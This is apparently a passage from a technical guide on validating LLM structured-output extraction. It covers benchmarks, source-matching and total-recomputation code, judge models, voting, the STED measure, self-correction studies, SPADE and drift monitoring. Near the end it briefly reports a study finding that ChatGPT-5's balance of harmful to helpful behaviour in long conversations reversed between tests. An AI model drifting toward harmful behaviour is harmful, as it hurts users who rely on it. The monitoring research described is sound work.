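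| Documents | Fields in schema | Valid outputs | Fields right, all outputs | Fields right, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 67 | 56.3 | 84 |
| Research papers | 16 | 39 | 20.8 | 54 |
| Résumés | 31 | 62 | 18.4 | 30 |
| Sports results | 12 | 90 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0 | 0 | None valid |

Overall, 51 percent of outputs were valid and 4.6 percent of fields were right. The financial reports make up 84 percent of all the fields, and without them 28.0 percent of fields were right. Ferguson and colleagues also report that 72.9 percent of fields in valid outputs were right. Their counts give 45 percent (844 of 1,874), so they probably counted fields differently when calculating the 72.9 percent.

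The sports results were nearly always valid but rarely correct. A single field can hold a whole list of athletes, and a mistake in the list's structure can make the whole field count as wrong even if most of the names and times are correct. Turning on the providers' schema enforcement reduced valid outputs from 107 to 77 of 210, largely because all three providers rejected the résumé schema.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on much simpler material, 995 short emails such as sick-leave notices. With the schema and an example in the prompt, the models failed to produce a usable object in 1,597 of 21,890 attempts and got 7,791 objects entirely right. Enforcing the schema as well cut the failures to 18, but the number of entirely correct objects fell slightly, to 7,646. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, made at least one mistake on 473 emails without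 enforcement and on 555 with it.

GPT-4o and the two best open models all got 51 or 52 percent of the emails entirely right when only the prompt described the schema. The scores might be this close because errors in the reference answers capped them. One published email contains no borrower ID, although its schema has a field for one. If the reference answer includes an ID, no model could match it. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in the reference answers of every structured-output dataset it examined. A company that labels its own test invoices should therefore have a second person check the labels.

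### Rules across fields

A program can compare one field with another. This code flags an explanation that mentions only the label the model didn't choose:

```python
words = obj["explanation"].lower()
other = "payment" if obj["label"] == "refund" else "refund"
suspicious = other in words and obj["label"] not in words
```

Checking that the explanation and label agree catches an output with "refund" in its explanation but `payment` as its label. It misses a credit note that the extractor records as a payment in both fields, because the fields are wrong but consistent.

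### Matching values to the source

Another check looks for the extracted total in the document. It has to allow for different notations:

```python
import re

def number_forms(x):
    english = f"{x:,.2f}"
    german = english.translate(str.maketrans(",.", ".,"))
    return {english, german,
            english.replace(",", ""), german.replace(".", "")}

def total_in_source(total, text):
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d[\d.,]*\d|\d", text)
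    return any(n in number_forms(total) for n in numbers)
```

For a total of 1234.50, the first function produces "1,234.50", "1.234,50", "1234.50" and "1234,50". The German credit note contains "1.234,50", so the correct total passes. For 1.2345, the function produces "1.23" and "1,23", which the note doesn't contain. The comparison has to match complete numbers, because a plain text search for "1.234" would find it at the start of "1.234,50" and accept the wrong total that masking can produce.

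The code raises a false alarm if an invoice shows "980" without cents. It also fails to catch a number that appears in the document but was taken from the wrong place, such as a subtotal before tax or the amount of an earlier invoice that the credit note mentions.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a different benchmark from the one of the same name above, requires more evidence. For each value, models must return the source page and a box around where the value appears, so a reviewer can quickly check a total, for example. They must return null for anything the document doesn't answer.

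### Recomputing totals

If the schema includes the individual items, a program can add them up:

```python
matches = abs(sum(obj["items"]) - obj["total"]) < 0.01
```

Suppose the credit note lists items of "1.000,00" and "234,50". An extractor that reads these as 1000 and 234.5 but returns a total of 1.2345 fails the check that the items add up to the total. But some German documents leave out the cents. If the items are "1.100" and "1.200" and the total is "2.300", an extractor that treats every point as a decimal point returns 1.1, 1.2 and 2.3. These add up, so the wrong values pass the check. Matching the total to the source would catch the error, because the document has "2.300", not "2.30".

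### A second model as judge

A developer can also send the document and the object to another model and ask whether the document supports each field. This works for values that are hard to check with a rule, such as the explanation. It misses errors that both models make. For example, two models trained mostly on English text might both read "1.234" as a little over one.

The value of a judge depends on how common errors are. Suppose it flags 80 percent of wrong objects and 5 percent of correct ones:

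| Per 1,000 documents | Wrong objects | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Wrong and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English invoices, 2 percent wrong | 20 | 16 | 49 | 4 |
| German credit notes, 30 percent wrong | 300 | 240 | 35 | 60 |

On the English invoices, three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, so a busy reviewer may start to ignore them all. On the credit notes, most flags are justified, but the judge misses fifteen times as many errors as on the invoices. The results could be even worse if the judge is also less accurate on the new documents.

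Goh and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, report that trust scores from their company, Cleanlab, found errors with 25 percent better precision and recall than judge models or token probabilities. They tested five models on four datasets. Cleanlab is promoting its own method, so developers should repeat the comparison on their documents before relying on the scores.

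### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model's errors vary from run to run, asking several times and taking the majority answer removes some of them. Suppose each of five answers is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837,

or about 84 percent. The gain shrinks if some documents cause the same error every time:

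| Documents | One answer right (%) | Majority of five right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult, errors independent | 70 | 84 |
| A fifth always wrong, the rest right 87.5 percent of the time | 70 | 79 |
| Three-tenths always wrong, the rest always right | 70 | 70 |

Distribution shift can cause shared errors of this kind. If the extractor misreads German notation on every run, five runs can agree on 1.2345 and all be wrong. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the right label on German credit notes has a probability of only 0.3, and the alternative is always `payment`, a majority vote of five is right only about 16 percent of the time.

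A model's repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of grade-school math problems with one answer and 88.2 percent with a vote among nine. If the answers had been independent and the questions equally difficult, the vote would have reached about 96 percent. A debate among three copies of the model, which also used nine answers, reached only 83.0 percent.

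A model's answers can also agree even when the reasoning behind them is unstable or contradictory, as *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* notes. The paper proposes asking the model to rank its own solutions and measuring how stable the ranking is.

At temperature zero, repeated answers are usually the same, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Voting on each field separately can also combine one run's explanation with another run's label, creating a contradiction that no single run contained. Choosing the whole object that is most similar to the others avoids this, but it requires a way to measure similarity.

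### Measuring consistency with STED

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, propose such a measure, called semantic tree edit distance. It treats each JSON object as a tree, with fields as branches, and finds the cheapest way to pair the branches of two trees regardless of their order. A language model's numerical representations of text determine how similar two names or phrases are. At each level, the similarity is

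1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × u) / m),

where d is the total cost of the pairs, u is the difference in the number of branches and m is the larger number of branches. If two objects have three fields each, two pairs match perfectly and the third costs 1, the similarity is about 0.67.

The measure is more sensitive to changes in structure than to changes in content. Nesting the fields differently lowered the similarity to 0, while scores averaged 0.981 for paraphrased values and 0.954 for values with a changed meaning. Wang and colleagues believe a threshold could separate these last two cases, but the scores for changed meanings had a standard deviation of 0.039, larger than the 0.027 gap between the averages. Renaming every field still gave 0.856, although a program that looks up `total` by name would find nothing.

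To rate a model, they compared ten answers to each of 75 prompts at nine temperatures. The score for a set of answers is

(1 / (1 + 2s))²⁰,

where s is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by the largest value it could have. All six models were more consistent in structure than in content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.999 for structure and 0.495 for content, and Nova Pro 0.728 and 0.340.

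These scores are easy to misread. An s of just 0.01 gives 0.67, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the content changed. The formula also uses only the spread of the similarities, not their average, so ten answers that all differed from one another to the same degree would score a perfect 1. A company could instead report the average similarity, which an earlier formula in the same paper calculates.

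*Object Aligner* (2026) criticizes STED for having no settings for individual fields and for always ignoring list order. The paper's own measure lets users specify in the schema whether order matters. In an invoice, the order of the items usually doesn't matter, but getting the total exactly right does.

### Can a model correct itself?

The easiest check would be to ask the extractor to review its own answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by having models from 2023 answer, look for problems in their answer, and then answer again. In one version, the researchers stopped as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

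| Model and questions | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing never helped when the models didn't have access to the right answer. They often failed to identify whether their answers were right, and they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones. Even the gains in the last column are weak evidence of self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so trying two of the remaining four at random would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its accuracy to about 88 percent.

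Some earlier reports of successful self-correction were due to instructions that the review prompt contained and the first prompt lacked. In a task that required a text to include certain words, Huang and colleagues put these instructions in the first prompt. A single answer then scored 81.8 percent, compared with 75.1 percent after several rounds of review.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concludes that models need to be told where an error is before they can correct it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer lowered its accuracy. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that, on moral questions, models tended to follow their own chain of thought over more helpful outside feedback.

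Current reasoning models often revise their steps as they work, so the results from 2023 may not apply to them. The more recent dual-role trials had mixed results. For the extractor, it seems safer to have a program find the error and tell the model which value is wrong and why, for example that the total doesn't appear in the document. The program should check the new answer too, because the model could respond by copying any other number from the page.

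### Deriving checks from prompt edits

When developers edit a prompt, they often unintentionally record what can go wrong. For example, they add "not exceeding 100 words" when an output is too long. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns such edits into checks. GPT-4 reads each change to the prompt, lists the requirements it implies and writes a Python function to test each one. If the invoice company had added "Do not convert currencies", the system might write a function that checks whether the extracted currency appears in the document.

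Some of these functions are poor. To check whether an answer avoided unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched it for phrases such as "unrelated". Other functions duplicate one another. False alarms also add up, so if each of ten independent checks wrongly flags 2 percent of good outputs, together they wrongly flag about 18 percent of them.

SPADE therefore uses a few dozen labeled outputs to choose a set of checks that together flag no more than a quarter of the good outputs. It is also designed to keep any check that is the only one covering a type of error. Shankar and colleagues compared this with a simple filter that evaluates each check separately.

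| | Simple filter | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Checks kept, nine applications | 235 | 168 |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged, average (%) | 32 | 10 |
| Bad outputs caught, average (%) | 99.7 | 93 |

False alarms fell by 21 percentage points, or about two-thirds, though the paper describes the drop as 21 percent. In an application that suggests outfits, the 67 checks from the simple filter wrongly flagged 88 percent of good outputs. SPADE's 40 checks wrongly flagged 22 percent of good outputs but caught only 62 percent of bad ones. The researchers chose and tested the checks on the same examples, so both methods would probably do worse on new outputs.

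Prompt edits also reflect only the failures a developer has already noticed. A company that has never received a German credit note has had no reason to write an instruction about German number formats, so SPADE cannot derive a check for them.

### Monitoring after release

A check passes or fails one output, and a record of its results can reveal changes over time. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 began adding markdown fences around its code. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* warns that such a change is hard to notice inside a larger pipeline. A daily count of parsing errors would have revealed it. A check that removed the fences and tested only the code would have shown an improvement.

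Other changes leave the format intact. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. No schema validator would have detected this change, although the finding comes from outside testing, not the provider, and the study didn't involve structured output.

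A problem that affects few documents can be hard to see in the overall failure rate. Suppose the company processes 1,000 documents a day and 2 percent normally fail some check. Chance alone makes the daily count vary between about 11 and 29, so six extra failures on German credit notes would not stand out. If the company counted German documents separately, 6 failures out of 20 would be obvious. The company should therefore record failures by language, supplier and document type.

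### Which checks detect a shift

Most of these checks examine outputs, so they detect an input shift only if it causes an error they can catch. Detecting the shift itself requires examining the inputs.

| Method | Detects new kinds of input? | Detects wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting languages, suppliers and lengths | Yes, if they differ in something counted | No |
| Rules, source matching, recomputed totals or a judge | No | Some |
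| Agreement between repeated answers | Only if answers start to vary | Only errors that vary |
| Rerunning old documents | No, but it can detect a changed model | Only on those documents |

The company could measure the shift in language with the total variation distance. If German documents rise from 2 to 10 percent of the mail and English ones fall from 98 to 90 percent, the distance is ½(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. This number can alert the company to the shift before any check fails. A person can then read the first German documents and add the corrected objects to the company's test set. The distance doesn't show whether the extractor reads German correctly, and it stays at zero if English suppliers start sending an unfamiliar kind of credit note.
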